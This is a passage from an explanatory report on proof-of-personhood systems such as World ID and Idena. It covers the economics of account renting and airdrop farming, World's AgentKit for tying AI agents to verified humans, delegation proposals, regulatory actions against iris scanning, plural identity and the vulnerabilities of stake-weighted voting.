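| Recovery by the original person | Keeping a bought account for long | A buyer who claims the reward quickly, or an owner who is happy with the rent |
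| Expiry | Keeping a bought account indefinitely | An owner who renews it for pay |

World began testing selfie checks in September 2024, according to Haig's *Worldcoin Pilots ‘Face Auth’ Account Verification To Prevent Fraud*. The phone compares the selfie with the picture the Orb took at enrolment. WorldDAO's *World ID* says nobody can be sure the phone is running the right software or receiving a real camera image. It therefore recommends selfie checks only when the stakes are fairly low. For higher stakes, the user would have to return to an Orb.

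Idena's ceremonies were also repeated checks on a real person, and thousands of people apparently passed them for operators. A selfie takes less effort than six puzzles, so paying someone to take one is unlikely to be much harder. Checks at unpredictable times would cause operators more trouble because account owners would have to be on call, but such checks would also lock out honest users who were asleep or offline.

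Recovery works more like Idena's stake. If the original owner can have the ID reissued at an Orb, a buyer can't rely on keeping it. But the owner recovers only the World ID, not the wallet, so the buyer keeps any tokens already collected. A buyer who pays $30 for an account profits after two $20 rewards if the seller hasn't reclaimed the ID by then.

WorldDAO suggests rejecting votes from any ID recovered after voting began, so that people can't recover an ID and vote again. An airdrop with a fixed claim period could use the same rule.

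World's April 2026 redesign also lets each identity have several keys, which users can revoke, according to Coinlive. An owner might therefore be able to lend an operator a key and revoke it later, which would make renting safer for the owner but less dependable for the operator.

Cryptographers have also developed a "proof of complete knowledge", which shows that someone can use a private key without restrictions. It can prevent a voter from selling a key that special hardware restricts to signing votes for a particular candidate. But as Ohlhaver and Nikulin point out, it does not show that the right person has the key. An operator with full access to a rented account could produce the proof as easily as its owner.

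### How many accounts can an operator rent?

The project behind World argued in its 2023 post *Humanness in the Age of AI* that proof of personhood severely limits bots, because 1,000 bot accounts would require 1,000 people willing to keep verifying them. This does limit bots, but the Indonesian operator on Idena reached more than 1,400 accounts within a year.

With renting, the farmer's profit becomes

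*n*(*R* − *r* − *k*) − *F*

where *r* is the rent per account, *k* is the other cost of running each account, and *n*, *R* and *F* are the number of accounts, the reward and the fixed costs, as before. If the uniqueness check is perfect, *n* can't exceed the number of verified people willing to rent out their accounts for *r*. Below this limit, every extra account makes money as long as the rent and running costs together are less than the reward.

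The number of willing people depends on the rent. Here is an example with invented numbers, ignoring *k* and *F*:

| Rent per account | People willing | Profit if the reward is $20 | Profit if the reward is $6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | 500 | $8,500 | $1,500 |
| $8 | 2,000 | $24,000 | −$4,000 |
| $15 | 4,000 | $20,000 | −$36,000 |

If the reward is $20, the operator does best by renting 2,000 accounts at $8 each. If the reward is $6, the operator does best by renting 500 accounts at $3 each. The size of the reward therefore affects how many accounts people rent out, even though the uniqueness check is perfect in both cases.

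Idena's operators competed for a fixed pool of rewards, so each extra account reduced what everyone else received. Suppose 5,000 honest people share $100,000, or $20 each. If renting an account costs $4 and enough people are willing to rent theirs out, competing operators can profitably add accounts until there are 25,000 in total, each earning $4. The honest participants would then receive a fifth of the money.

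An operator might not need much money to start. In *Sybil minions*, the computer scientist Bryan Ford models an attack on systems that verify people in random groups. The attacker doubles the number of false identities in each round, and the income from these identities pays the helpers who keep them verified.

A uniqueness check is useful even if people can rent out their accounts. The ROBO farm had about 7,500 accounts, and a working check would have forced its operator to find that many people. But each account received over $1,000, so the operator could have paid each person several hundred dollars and still made a large profit.

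Competition between operators should push rents up towards the reward. Owners will also demand more if they know what their accounts can earn and can easily collect it themselves. Platforms can help by making rewards simple to claim and easy to spend. Agents might also help honest owners by handling their claims.

### Unique people, but not independent ones

*The economic security of Proof of Personhood services* says that airdrops and democratic votes need each key to belong to a unique person "acting under their own agency". A uniqueness check establishes only that the person is unique. Even if an iris scan is very expensive to fake, an attacker needs to pay no more than the rent a verified person will accept.

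Agents make it easier for one operator to use many rented accounts. Idena's accounts needed little attention between ceremonies, but another platform might require posts, discussions or varied transactions. If each account needs ten minutes of work a day, one person working eight hours can run 48 of them. An operator could instead give each agent an account's key and separate instructions, and contact the account's owner only when the platform requires a selfie. The main limits would then be the cost of running the agents and the number of people the operator could find and pay.

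Verified people may not need to hand over a phone to rent out their accounts. In March 2026 World introduced AgentKit, which lets agents act on behalf of verified humans, according to Biometric Update's *World shifts from crypto identity experiment to enterprise proof of humanity*. This is legitimate if the owner decides what the agent does. But if an operator supplies the agent, instructs it and keeps its earnings, the owner has in effect rented out the account. There seems to be no published case of a farm that combined rented accounts with AI agents, but none of the steps requires new technology.

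Platforms can still search transaction records for signs that one operator controls several accounts, as the Idena study did. But Idena's operators were fairly easy to find, partly because Idena had no penalty for running a pool and they had little reason to hide. If a platform excluded rented accounts, operators would have good reason to send the proceeds to separate wallets and have agents vary the accounts' behaviour.

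## Can an agent act under a verified person's identity?

Personal agents such as OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse browse and shop for people. Most websites block automated traffic, according to PYMNTS's *World and Coinbase Turn AI Agents Into Trusted Shoppers*. This used to turn away few customers, but a site that blocks all software now also turns away people who send an agent to buy something. Amazon blocked Muse shortly after its launch. EconoTimes reported that World cited this case in October 2026 and argued that sites will need limits on requests and purchases, because agents can multiply while the human population is finite. World has an interest in per-person limits, since it runs an identity check that could enforce them.

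The simplest way to let an agent act for someone is to give it that person's login. OpenAI's earlier agent Operator had users log in through a browser it controlled, which stored their logins as cookies. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call this insecure because it makes it harder for users to withdraw access, restrict what the agent does or check afterwards what it did. The site also can't tell the agent from its user. The alternative is to give the agent its own key and have the person authorise that key.

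### Payment inside a web request

World built its system for agents around x402, a payment protocol from the crypto exchange Coinbase and the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare. The name comes from "402 Payment Required", one of the standard replies that a web server can send, like the 404 for a missing page. A purchase takes four steps:

1. The agent requests some data or a service.
2. The server replies with code 402, a price and the forms of payment it accepts, such as USDC, a token designed to stay at one dollar.
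3. The agent signs a payment with its wallet's key and repeats the request.
4. The server checks the payment and sends what the agent asked for.

Nobody has to approve each payment by hand, so an agent can buy things worth a fraction of a cent.

Charging agents through x402 covers the server's costs but doesn't show how many people are behind the payments. That may be enough for a search engine, since an operator who pays for every search is a good customer. A platform that gives away tokens once per person also needs to know when two agents belong to the same person. Otherwise, an operator can pay one cent a thousand times to collect $20 a thousand times. In the formula for the farmer's profit, x402 only adds the price to *c*, the cost of each account.

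### How AgentKit links agents to a person

World released a toolkit for this, AgentKit, as a beta on 17 March 2026. The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing* describes it as a way for verified people to delegate their World ID to agents. Two companies that use it have published instructions: Exa, a search service for software, and Browserbase, which rents out browsers for agents to control. According to Exa's *World AgentKit* and Browserbase's *AgentKit quickstart*, it works like this:

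1. The owner gives a registration program the address of the agent's wallet and approves the link in World's app. Browserbase specifies that the owner must have enrolled at an Orb.
2. The program records the wallet in AgentBook, a register on World's own blockchain. AgentBook links the wallet to an anonymous identifier for its owner. All of one person's agents have the same identifier.
3. When the agent contacts Exa, the 402 reply contains a challenge as well as a price. The challenge is a short message with the site's name, the time and a random value.
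4. The agent signs the challenge with its wallet's key and sends it back.
5. Exa checks the signature and looks up the wallet in AgentBook to find the owner's identifier.
6. If that owner still has free requests left, Exa answers without charge. Otherwise the agent has to pay.

Exa gives each verified person 100 free searches a month and, separately, 100 free requests for the contents of web pages. All of a person's agents share these allowances. Other sites can set their own terms. AgentLair (2026), a service for agents, lists free access, a free trial and payment as possible policies once a site has looked up an agent's owner.

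Browserbase uses the proof to decide which browser a paying agent gets. If the proof is valid, the agent gets a browser that websites see as "Verified". If it is missing or invalid, Browserbase supplies a standard browser without reporting an error. At both companies, then, an agent without a verified owner can still buy access, but without the discount or upgrade that comes with the proof.

In mid-2026 World opened AgentKit to people who use ready-made agents, including Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw, Unchained reported. To demonstrate it, World offered 500 hats, limited to one per verified person no matter how many agents that person ran. Agents found the shop through Exa, applied a discount and completed the orders, and buyers in the US, Germany, Japan and the UK claimed all 500. This shows that the whole process works with real shops and real agents, but it was a weak test of the limit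 because one discounted hat gives an operator little reason to rent somebody's identity.

### Three claims per person

Suppose a platform offers three free claims, each worth $2. It could apply this limit to each agent or to each verified person:

| Participant | Verified people | Agents | Claims if the limit is per agent | Claims if the limit is per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
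| Enthusiast with many agents | 1 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 3 |
| Operator with rented identities | 500 | 500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |

With a limit per person, an operator no longer gains anything by copying agents. But the operator in the third row rents identities and still collects 1,500 claims worth $3,000, the same as without the limit. This operator makes a profit if each identity costs less than $6 to rent and run.

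The platform can make renting less attractive by lowering the limit to one claim per person, which would make an identity worth only $2 there. But an operator can use the same identity on every site that accepts it. If 20 sites each offer claims worth $6, one identity is worth $120, four times the $30 that buyers paid for some World IDs in 2023. Each site's offer may seem too small to attract farming, and no site controls the total.

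Small allowances still seem fairly safe. If each free request to Exa saved an operator one cent, a verified identity would save at most $2 a month, so recovering $30 would take at least 15 months.

### What the delegation proves

If the Orb and AgentBook worked correctly, a valid proof shows that a distinct person enrolled, that this person authorised the wallet, and that whoever sent the request has the wallet's key. A site can use AgentKit to check whether two agents have the same owner, but not to find out who the owner is. The Defiant quotes Erik Reppel of Coinbase, who founded x402, calling payments the "how" of agents' commerce and identity the "who", which overstates what the site learns.

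The proof doesn't show that the owner chose the task, is supervising the agent or will receive what it earns. An operator can pay a verified person to approve a wallet address, and the resulting proof looks exactly like an honest user's. AgentKit may make such renting easier because registration happens only once, whereas operators on Idena had to bring people back for a test every one to three weeks.

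Nor does it show that the owners are acting independently, since 500 of them may simply have given their agents the same popular template.

A site could ask the owner to confirm an agent's important actions. According to AI News, World is working with the software company Vercel on a version of this. Developers can add a human check at any point in an agent's work, and the record of that work includes the check. This is better evidence that somebody was present for the important actions. An operator using rented identities would need their owners to be available for each check, and the owners would probably charge more. But honest users delegate tasks partly to avoid interruptions, so a site can't ask too often.

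### Stolen keys and revocation

The agent needs its private key to sign challenges, so in Browserbase's example the key is stored in the agent's software settings. Anyone who copies the key can act as a human-backed agent. A signed proof expires after five minutes, which limits the damage if someone intercepts it, but a thief with the key can keep making new proofs.

A thief can use up the owner's free requests but can't create a new allowance, because the site counts by person. A bigger risk may be getting the owner banned. If the thief breaks a site's rules and the site blocks the owner's identifier, all of the owner's agents lose access. The thief could also spend the owner's money if the same wallet makes payments. Browserbase allows a single wallet for convenience but also supports separate ones, which are safer.

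To stop a thief, the owner has to remove the stolen wallet from AgentBook, but neither company's guide includes instructions for this. Ending a browser session doesn't remove the wallet. Browserbase checks the proof only when a session begins, so an agent already running would keep its verified browser until the session ends. World's April redesign lets people revoke the keys to their World ID, but it is unclear whether this also cancels agents they have already registered.

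A thief needs only a moment to claim a platform's token airdrop, and revoking the wallet afterwards won't get the tokens back. The rightful owner may also find that the platform has already counted their claim.

### Can sites link what a person's agents do?

Exa needs only a wallet's address to look up its owner's identifier in AgentBook, and any other site that uses AgentKit can do the same. Two sites that compared their records could see that the same anonymous person had used both, even if that person used a different wallet for each, because all the wallets lead to the same identifier. If one site also knew the person's name, perhaps from a delivery address, it could attach the name to everything the others had recorded. World ID's nullifiers were designed to prevent this kind of linking by giving each application a different value.

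Browserbase offers more privacy because its own server checks the proof without revealing the wallet or the World ID to the websites the agent visits. But those websites can't count claims per person. If 1,000 verified browsers visit a site, its operator can't tell whether they belong to 1,000 people or to one, and would have to rely on Browserbase to enforce a limit.

A proof with a different identifier for each site would allow counting without this kind of linking. The Defiant reported in March that World planned a more advanced AgentKit for the next version of its protocol, so the arrangement may change.

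### Two broader proposals for delegation

AgentKit's registration links a wallet to a person, but the published instructions give no way to state what the agent may do. South and colleagues treat stating those permissions as a central requirement in their paper at the ICML machine-learning conference. They argue that a site should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, which user the agent acts for, and what that user has permitted it to do.

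The design extends OAuth 2.0, the protocol that lets someone give an app access to their calendar without revealing a password, and OpenID Connect, which adds a way to confirm who the user is. The user logs in to an identity provider, registers the agent there, and issues a delegation token. This is a signed permission that could, for example, let the agent buy a flight from a particular booking service within a spending limit. The service can check the token with the provider before it accepts the order.

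This would help honest users control their agents, and it fits systems that many websites already have. Its protection against Sybil attacks depends on the identity provider, because someone with 50 accounts there can authorise agents from all 50. South and colleagues want some online spaces to admit only agents with verified human principals, which would require a provider that checks that each person has only one account.

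*Verified Human Root Attestation for Agent Delegation Chains and Audit Records* (Zagarella, August 2026) proposes a system that would let an auditor establish, perhaps years later, that an identified person authorised what an agent did. When someone delegates authority, an issuer signs an attestation that this person has just passed a biometric check. The attestation contains no biometric data. It includes a reference to the person's identity credential, the time and strength of the check, and an address where others can find out whether the attestation is still valid.

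Zagarella also covers agents that pass work to other agents. For example, an agent booking a trip might give a second agent permission to book only the hotel. Each agent in the chain can narrow the permission, but none can remove the reference to the original attestation. If the person revokes the attestation, every later permission in the chain becomes invalid. A site must reject an action if the chain is presented as having a human origin but the attestation is missing, out of date or revoked. This rule is stricter than Browserbase's practice of quietly supplying a standard browser, and it is better for an airdrop because a failed check should mean no payment.

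However, the draft doesn't provide a way to count claims. Each attestation is valid for a single act of delegation, and a person can delegate as often as they like. Zagarella wants to prevent others from linking a person's attestations across contexts, but a site that limits each person to three claims needs to link the attestations it receives from the same person. The draft also leaves the quality of the biometric check to other certification schemes.

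| | AgentKit | South and colleagues | Zagarella |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Limits per person | Control over what an agent may do | Accountability for what it did |
| What a site can verify | Whether agents have the same anonymous owner | The user, the agent and its permissions | That an identified person passed a check when delegating |
| Limit on one person's many agents | Yes, if the site counts by person | Only if the provider allows one account per person | None specified |
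| Status | In use, released as a beta in March 2026 | Research proposal | Individual draft, expires in February 2027 |

In principle, a platform could combine the three, with a separate count for each site, limited permissions and an attestation that the owner can revoke. It would still accept a verified person who knowingly authorises an operator's agent.

No common standard exists yet. Zagarella's proposal is an internet draft, which anyone can submit, and the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet, has not adopted it. Another candidate is KYA-OS (Know Your Agent Operating System), which the identity company Vouched donated to the Decentralized Identity Foundation, an industry group, in March 2026. The foundation's announcement, *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS*, describes it as a standard for both identity and delegation.

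### How many people use it?

There seems to be no published count of the agents registered in AgentBook or of the people who registered them. World reports nearly 18 million verified people, but that is only an upper limit on the number of owners. The clearest evidence of use so far is the 500 hats, which came from a promotion.

The Defiant reported in March that the number of agents using ERC-8004, a separate blockchain standard for agents, had grown from 337 to nearly 130,000 since the start of the year. That figure doesn't measure AgentKit use, and one operator could have registered thousands of the agents.

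World has continued to look for larger customers, launching a set of World ID products for banks in October 2026. Abrams (2026), in *World launches World ID suite for banks*, reported that World named Bain Capital and VanEck Funds among its design partners but did not name any bank that had started using the products. That month World used OpenAI's Dots as an example of agents that might carry its proofs, but EconoTimes noted that World announced no partnership or integration with OpenAI.

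The small number of verified people limits what sites can do with AgentKit. The 18 million people verified so far are about 0.2% of the world's population, and Axios reported in April that World had struggled to persuade everyday internet users to sign up. A shop that admitted only agents with a World ID would currently turn away nearly everyone who sends an agent. It can offer verified owners something extra, as Exa does, but it needs another way to serve the rest.

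## What are the objections to iris scans, and how do their defenders answer?

World ID can limit rewards to one per person only if people are willing to have their irises scanned and the law allows it. Regulators in Europe, Asia and Africa have restricted the scans. Some objections concern how World has run the project, while others apply to any system that gives each person a single identity. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded Ethereum, covers both kinds in *What do I think about biometric proof of personhood?* (2023). He still supports proof of personhood because without it one person could pretend to be ten thousand.

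### Nobody can replace a stolen iris

People can't replace their irises if the data leaks, as they could a password. *Some rough impressions of Worldcoin* (2023) noted fears that the project, now called World, might eventually misuse its biometric data. World replies that it doesn't keep the photographs. The Orb encrypts them, sends them to the user's phone and deletes its own copy, an arrangement World calls personal custody. The Spanish data protection agency (AEPD, 2026) doubts that this gives users full control, because they can access the data only through World's app.

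World has to keep the iris code in some form to recognise a person who enrols twice. Anyone who can scan your eye could find out whether you have a World ID, and the code might reveal your sex, ethnicity or a medical condition. Buterin thought this was acceptable because street cameras already capture far more.

World went further in its answer to BayLDA (2025), the Bavarian authority that investigated it because its European subsidiary was based there, and argued that iris codes are not even personal data. It said that the codes carry no name, and that an outsider could not match one to a person without the Orb's infrared cameras and World's unpublished algorithm. But World has since published the Orb's hardware design for others to inspect, which weakens this defence. It is also hard for World to maintain that a code reveals nothing about who someone is when the code's whole purpose is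 to pick that person out among millions.

BayLDA reprimanded the Worldcoin Foundation, which was then responsible for the data, for storing the codes as plain text from July 2023 to May 2024. World then replaced each stored code with two shares, held by different companies. Here is a simplified example with a code of three bits:

| | Bit 1 | Bit 2 | Bit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored code | 1 | 0 | 1 |
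| Company A's share | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| Company B's share | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| Newcomer's code | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In each column, the last digit of the two shares' sum is the stored bit (7 + 4 = 11, so the bit is 1). Each share alone is a random number. To compare the codes, each company adds its shares where the newcomer has a 0 and subtracts them where the newcomer has a 1. A gets 7 + 2 − 5 = 4, and B gets 4 + 8 − 6 = 6. They add these results to the number of 1s in the newcomer's code, which gives 4 + 6 + 1 = 11. The last digit is 1, so the codes differ in one place. Neither company has seen the stored code.

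Whoever combines the shares can recover every code, so the protection depends on who holds them. In the first version, one holder was a subsidiary of the Worldcoin Foundation and the other a subsidiary of Tools for Humanity, the company that makes the Orb. Both used Amazon's cloud for the calculations, and both still received each newcomer's code in plain text. Their contract included a penalty for combining the shares, but both companies worked on the same project. World's current arrangement with outside universities is much better, because combining the shares would require the help of institutions that would be risking their own reputations.

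Jeff John Roberts writes in *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'* (2026) that World's cryptography creates no central database. This is true only in the sense that no single party can read the codes.

### Can people consent freely if World pays them?

World gave tokens to new users, many of whom were poor. Buterin expected most people to accept $30 for an iris scan without knowing what the scan was for. That is about 42 hours' pay at the median Indonesian wage that the Idena study used.

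In May 2025 the High Court of Kenya held in *Republic v Tools for Humanity Corporation (US) & 8 others* (2025) that consent given in exchange for tokens was not free, specific or informed. The judge also objected that Orb operators had installed the app and accepted its terms on users' behalf, so some users had hardly consented at all. The companies had also started work without registering as data handlers, had not carried out the required impact assessment, and had continued after Kenya's data commissioner told them to restrict their processing.

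The Philippine privacy commission similarly found in October 2025 that the token payments amounted to "undue influence", according to Torpey (2026) in *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes*.

World's basic reply is that nobody has to take part. Buterin adds that a token gives people a reason to learn how the system works and, if they have sold their ID, to enrol again and cancel the one they sold. This is a good argument for paying people who already understand the offer, but it doesn't help those who sign up for cash and only later learn what they agreed to. World told the AEPD in January 2026 that it would try rewarding people in Spain with digital subscriptions and benefits from local or online services instead of tokens. These are still an inducement, though probably a weaker one for somebody who needs cash.

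Platforms that pay rewards create the same problem. If a project offers a $1,000 airdrop only to people with a World ID, it is paying them to have their eyes scanned, even if World pays nothing. The Kenyan order covers World's companies and agents, and it is unclear how a court would treat another project's airdrop.

Employers may also pressure people to have their irises scanned. Torpey reports that World now offers to place Orbs in offices so that staff can prove on Zoom calls that they are human. An employee may find it harder to refuse an employer than a stranger offering tokens.

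### If people can delete their codes, can they enrol twice?

World asked newcomers for consent to compare their iris codes with the stored ones. To keep those codes and compare them with later newcomers' codes, it relied on "legitimate interest", a ground in the EU's data protection law (the GDPR) that lets an organisation process data without consent if its reasons outweigh the person's rights. BayLDA ruled that keeping and reusing the codes this way also needs explicit consent, and that people must be able to have their codes and shares erased.

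World had argued that letting users delete their codes would "fatally defeat the purpose" of the system. Someone who deletes a code looks like a new person and can enrol again. BayLDA's own report describes how a user banned from a website could return this way. World had offered deletion for about five weeks in spring 2024, but withdrew it when it introduced shares, arguing that shares are not personal data.

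For rewards, the conflict is less serious than World suggests. Someone could claim $20, delete the code, enrol again and claim again. An airdrop can prevent this by accepting only IDs that existed on a fixed date. A platform that pays monthly can make each new ID wait until the next month, so nobody receives more than one payment in any month. Deletion still defeats permanent limits, such as a lifetime ban or a free trial limited to one per person.

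### What regulators have ordered

Spain was the first to act among the cases below, pausing World's data collection after complaints that it had scanned minors, according to Forkast's *Spain hits pause on Worldcoin's data collection over privacy concerns*. BCLP's *Worldcoin directed by HK data privacy regulator to cease operations* (2024) explains that Hong Kong's privacy commissioner found World had broken rules on data collection, retention, transparency, and access and correction.

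| Place and date | Order | Main grounds | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain, March 2024 | Stop collecting and using data for three months | Minors, poor information, no way to withdraw consent | Forkast |
| Hong Kong, May 2024 | Stop scanning faces and irises | "Unnecessary and excessive" collection, among other breaches | BCLP, Torpey |
| Bavaria, December 2024 | Erase earlier codes and shares, obtain explicit consent, allow deletion | No valid legal basis, no right to erasure, poor security until May 2024 | BayLDA |
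| Kenya, May 2025 | Delete the data, and collect no more without an impact assessment or with token-induced consent | No registration or impact assessment, invalid consent | High Court of Kenya |
| Philippines, October 2025 | Cease and desist | Token payments made consent invalid | Torpey |
| Spain, February 2026 | Formal warning | Planned scans might breach the GDPR | AEPD |

Torpey also links to reports that Portugal ordered World to stop collecting data in March 2024 and that Indonesia suspended the project in May 2025.

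The Kenyan order has had the clearest effect. The Katiba Institute, which brought the case with other groups, says World has deleted the data under official supervision.

The Bavarian decision applies to data collected through World's European subsidiary. BayLDA's *First results of the "Worldcoin" investigation* (2024) calls it an initial order. Its deadlines start only when the decision becomes definitive, and World complained that they were too short. If World missed every deadline, it would owe €440,000 in penalty payments, a modest sum for a project that raised $52.5 million from a token sale in July 2026. BayLDA can impose separate fines for the violations. It left the security of the split codes for a later examination.

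World later promised to stop its activity in Spain, according to the AEPD's *Worldcoin commits to stop its activity in Spain*. It planned to return in February 2026 with an Orb location in Barcelona. By then it argued that its new system anonymizes data as soon as the data leaves the Orb. The AEPD replied with a warning that an iris code still appears to be biometric data, because World uses it to confirm that a person is unique. The agency also searched World's privacy documents and could not find the legal basis for processing biometric data. PPC Land's *Spain's data regulator warns World's iris scan operator over GDPR risks* points out that the warning was neither a fine nor a finding that World had broken the law. The warning still worked, at least for a time. Three days later the agency said the relaunch had been postponed, according to MLex's *'Tools for Humanity' Spanish relaunch postponed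 due to privacy concerns, DPA says* (2026).

### People who can't reach an Orb

In 2023 there were only a few hundred Orbs, and Buterin doubted that there would ever be one within five kilometres of everyone. Kenya would need nearly 9,000 to cover its whole area at that distance, though far fewer would reach most of its people. Some people have eye injuries that prevent a scan. Where a regulator has banned the Orb, residents can't enrol in their own country, so a platform that requires a World ID excludes them however carefully it treats their data.

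Defenders' best answer is that other methods exclude people too. A newcomer to a vouching system has to know an existing member, which can confine the system to one community in one country. Passports don't help stateless people. India's Aadhaar identity system used biometrics because nothing else could enrol such a large population quickly without a lot of fraud. That shows mass enrolment is possible, but Aadhaar had government backing. The sensible response for a platform is to accept either World ID or another strong credential, although one person might then use both to claim rewards twice.

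### One company makes the Orbs

When Buterin wrote in 2023, Tools for Humanity was the only maker of Orbs. Outsiders can't tell whether a particular Orb contains a backdoor. If it did, whoever controlled the backdoor could create as many fake identities as they liked, and the rest of the system would accept them.

World's product chief, Tiago Sada, told Fortune that "everything is open source and auditable". Experts can check the published designs for mistakes, but somebody also has to inspect the Orbs in use to confirm that they follow those designs. World has proposed regular audits, which Buterin compares to inspections of nuclear sites.

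World has also said it wants other companies to make Orbs. This would reduce World's power but could make the system less secure, because a single bad manufacturer can produce unlimited false identities. If each manufacturer had a 2% chance of being hacked or corrupt in a given year, the chance of having at least one bad manufacturer that year would be 2% with one manufacturer and about 18% with ten.

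Buterin would limit the damage from a bad Orb by letting people prove which Orb or manufacturer their ID came from. Platforms could then reject all IDs from that Orb, though honest people who had enrolled there would also lose theirs and have to enrol again. Naming the Orb would also reduce privacy, because if it enrolled 500 people, the ID's holder must be one of them. A zero-knowledge proof could avoid this by showing only that the ID did not come from a banned Orb.

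Governments are harder to guard against, because they could scan people at the border and keep control of their IDs, or ban independent Orbs so that nobody could enrol again to cancel an ID the government holds. Buterin thinks people could detect such abuse and disable the Orbs involved, but he sees little that would protect people under a truly hostile government.

### What if you want two identities?

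World's zero-knowledge (ZK) cryptography hides which person is behind an account, but Buterin's *Does digital ID have risks even if it's ZK-wrapped?* (2025) argues that people can lose privacy anyway, because someone who wants to post under a pseudonym usually needs a second account. An ordinary person can get about five Google accounts today, but a social network that accepts one account per World ID would limit each user to one. A passport-based system would have the same effect.

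Cryptography also can't stop a government or employer from demanding the secret key that links a person's accounts. World ID could require each website's help to calculate a user's identifier for that site, so that users couldn't prove the link on their own. Buterin notes that this would make coercion harder but not impossible, and that it wouldn't work for a simple blockchain program, which can't take part in the calculation.

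Buterin's earlier essay suggested letting each person open up to five profiles. In 2025 he criticised fixed limits like this, because anybody who knows the limit can demand to see all five. A platform that allows several profiles could still pay each person only once, without knowing which profiles belong together, by giving each profile its own nullifier and using a separate one for the person's monthly payment. If the payment depended on a profile's posts, users would have to choose which profile to claim with.

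This works only if platforms want it. Buterin expects most of them to choose the simplest design, with a single account per person.

### Altman's two companies

Sam Altman runs OpenAI and co-founded World. Torpey complains that Altman helps cause the problem World is meant to solve, because OpenAI's Sora 2 app, launched in 2025, led to a flood of realistic fake videos. Sada replies that users don't have to give their photographs to Altman or anyone else at World.

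Other companies also make convincing fakes and capable agents, so the demand for proof of personhood would exist without OpenAI. The conflict of interest matters for who should control the list of verified people, though not for whether an Orb can recognise an iris. It is also a reason to be careful with World's claims about how urgently everyone needs its product. Bain Capital and Pantera Capital are among the first partners for the Zoom product, but their interest is weak evidence that the product is good, because Bain's crypto arm and Pantera have also bought World's token.

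### Does a less invasive check let in more farmers?

Buterin's 2023 essay rated three kinds of proof of personhood:

| Method | Privacy | Accessibility | Decentralisation | Resistance to fake people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vouching | Low | Fairly low | Fairly high | High if done well |
| Face video on a phone | Fairly low | High | Fairly high | Low |
| Iris scan at an Orb | Fairly high | Medium | Fairly low | Medium |

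The iris scan protects privacy better than the alternatives, though it looks more intrusive. Proof of Humanity publishes its members' faces, and vouching can expose who knows whom. Buterin predicted that AI would be able to defeat phone-based checks within another one or two years, and that period has passed.

The protection a platform gives up by avoiding iris scans depends on the cost of renting an account. An operator will rent a real person's account or forge a false one, whichever is cheaper. If a fake eye costs $10,000, a fake video $40 and a rented account $30, the operator pays $30 whether the platform uses iris scans or video. Buterin reported in 2023 that neither World nor Proof of Humanity was seeing many deepfakes, because hiring real people was cheap and easy.

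The difference appears when an operator wants many accounts. In the earlier renting example with a $20 reward, profit peaked at $24,000 because rents rose as the operator needed more people. If the operator could instead forge accounts for $5 each, 10,000 of them would make $150,000, and the price per account would not rise. A weaker check may therefore be good enough for a small giveaway, but it is dangerous for a large airdrop.

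Digitally signed government credentials avoid much of this trade-off, because they are hard to forge and don't require a new biometric scan. The AEPD told World to consider whether a non-biometric method would be equally effective, and Europe's planned identity wallets are an obvious candidate. But such credentials bring back dependence on governments, which can issue false identities themselves.

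### Several identities, one limit

Buterin's preferred solution is "pluralistic identity", in which people can use many kinds of ID and no issuer dominates. Ideally, *N* identities would cost a total of *N*², so a second identity would be affordable but a thousand would be very expensive. He bases the square on an argument about voting. Someone with ten times the resources of another person can buy ten times the votes and has ten times as much to gain from each one, for a hundredfold advantage in total. In an example from IPTF's *Resilient plural identity*, one person might vote in a DAO under one identity and post in a research forum under another, each based on a different source.

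For a platform that pays *R* per identity, the operator's profit under this rule is

*NR* − *kN*²

where *k* is the cost of the first identity. The profit is highest at *N* = *R*/2*k*. If *k* is $1, the results are:

| Reward per identity | Most profitable number | Total cost | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | 3 | $9 | $9 |
| $20 | 10 | $100 | $100 |
| $1,000 | 500 | $250,000 | $250,000 |

One person's total is therefore limited, but the limit grows with the square of the reward. It is low enough when the reward is $6, but useless at the roughly $1,000 that each account received in the ROBO airdrop. Renting identities weakens the limit further. Ten identities cost one person $100, but ten people can get one each for a total of $10, so an operator who rents from them pays only that $10 plus their rent.

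No existing system charges by this formula. An issuer would have to know how many identities a person already has, which is what a pseudonym is supposed to hide. Buterin relies instead on most people having a few forms of ID and finding each additional one harder to get. This stops working if one form becomes so common that every site can demand it. Buterin would therefore like World to help start a large vouching network, with its verified people as the first members, rather than become everyone's only ID.

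A platform can still set a firm limit on what each person collects by dividing the reward among the forms of ID it accepts. If it accepts five forms that it can't link and pays $4 for each, nobody collects more than $20. But a person with only one form gets $4, and these are often the people overlapping identities were supposed to include. The limit also holds only if each form is hard to obtain twice. If one of the five were a phone number, an operator could buy 1,000 verification codes at the average US price for $260 and collect $4,000.

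## Does weighting votes by stake stop fake accounts?

Stake-weighted voting avoids counting people, but anyone with enough money can buy influence openly. In July 2026 an attacker spent about $4.4 million on tokens and used their votes to transfer a treasury worth about $20 million.

### Why splitting a holding gains nothing

Suppose a voter divides *W* tokens among *n* accounts. If each token carries one vote, the accounts together have

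*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ = *W*

votes, exactly as many as a single account would have. Splitting only adds fees.

This rule lets large holders dominate, so some designers prefer quadratic voting, which gives each account the square root of its tokens. Someone with 100 times as many tokens then gets only ten times as many votes, provided everybody uses one account. A holder who splits *W* tokens equally among *n* accounts gets

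*n* × √(*W*/*n*) = √(*nW*)

votes. With 10,000 tokens, the results are:

| Accounts | Tokens in each | Votes from each | Total votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 100 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 1 | 10,000 |

The same problem affects any rule that favours small holders. Let *f*(*w*) be the votes of an account with *w* tokens, and suppose that votes per token, *f*(*w*)/*w*, fall as the holding grows. If a holder splits *a* + *b* tokens into two accounts, each account gets more votes per token than the whole did. The first has more than *a* × *f*(*a* + *b*)/(*a* + *b*) votes and the second more than *b* × *f*(*a* + *b*)/(*a* + *b*). Adding these gives

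*f*(*a*) + *f*(*b*) > *f*(*a* + *b*)

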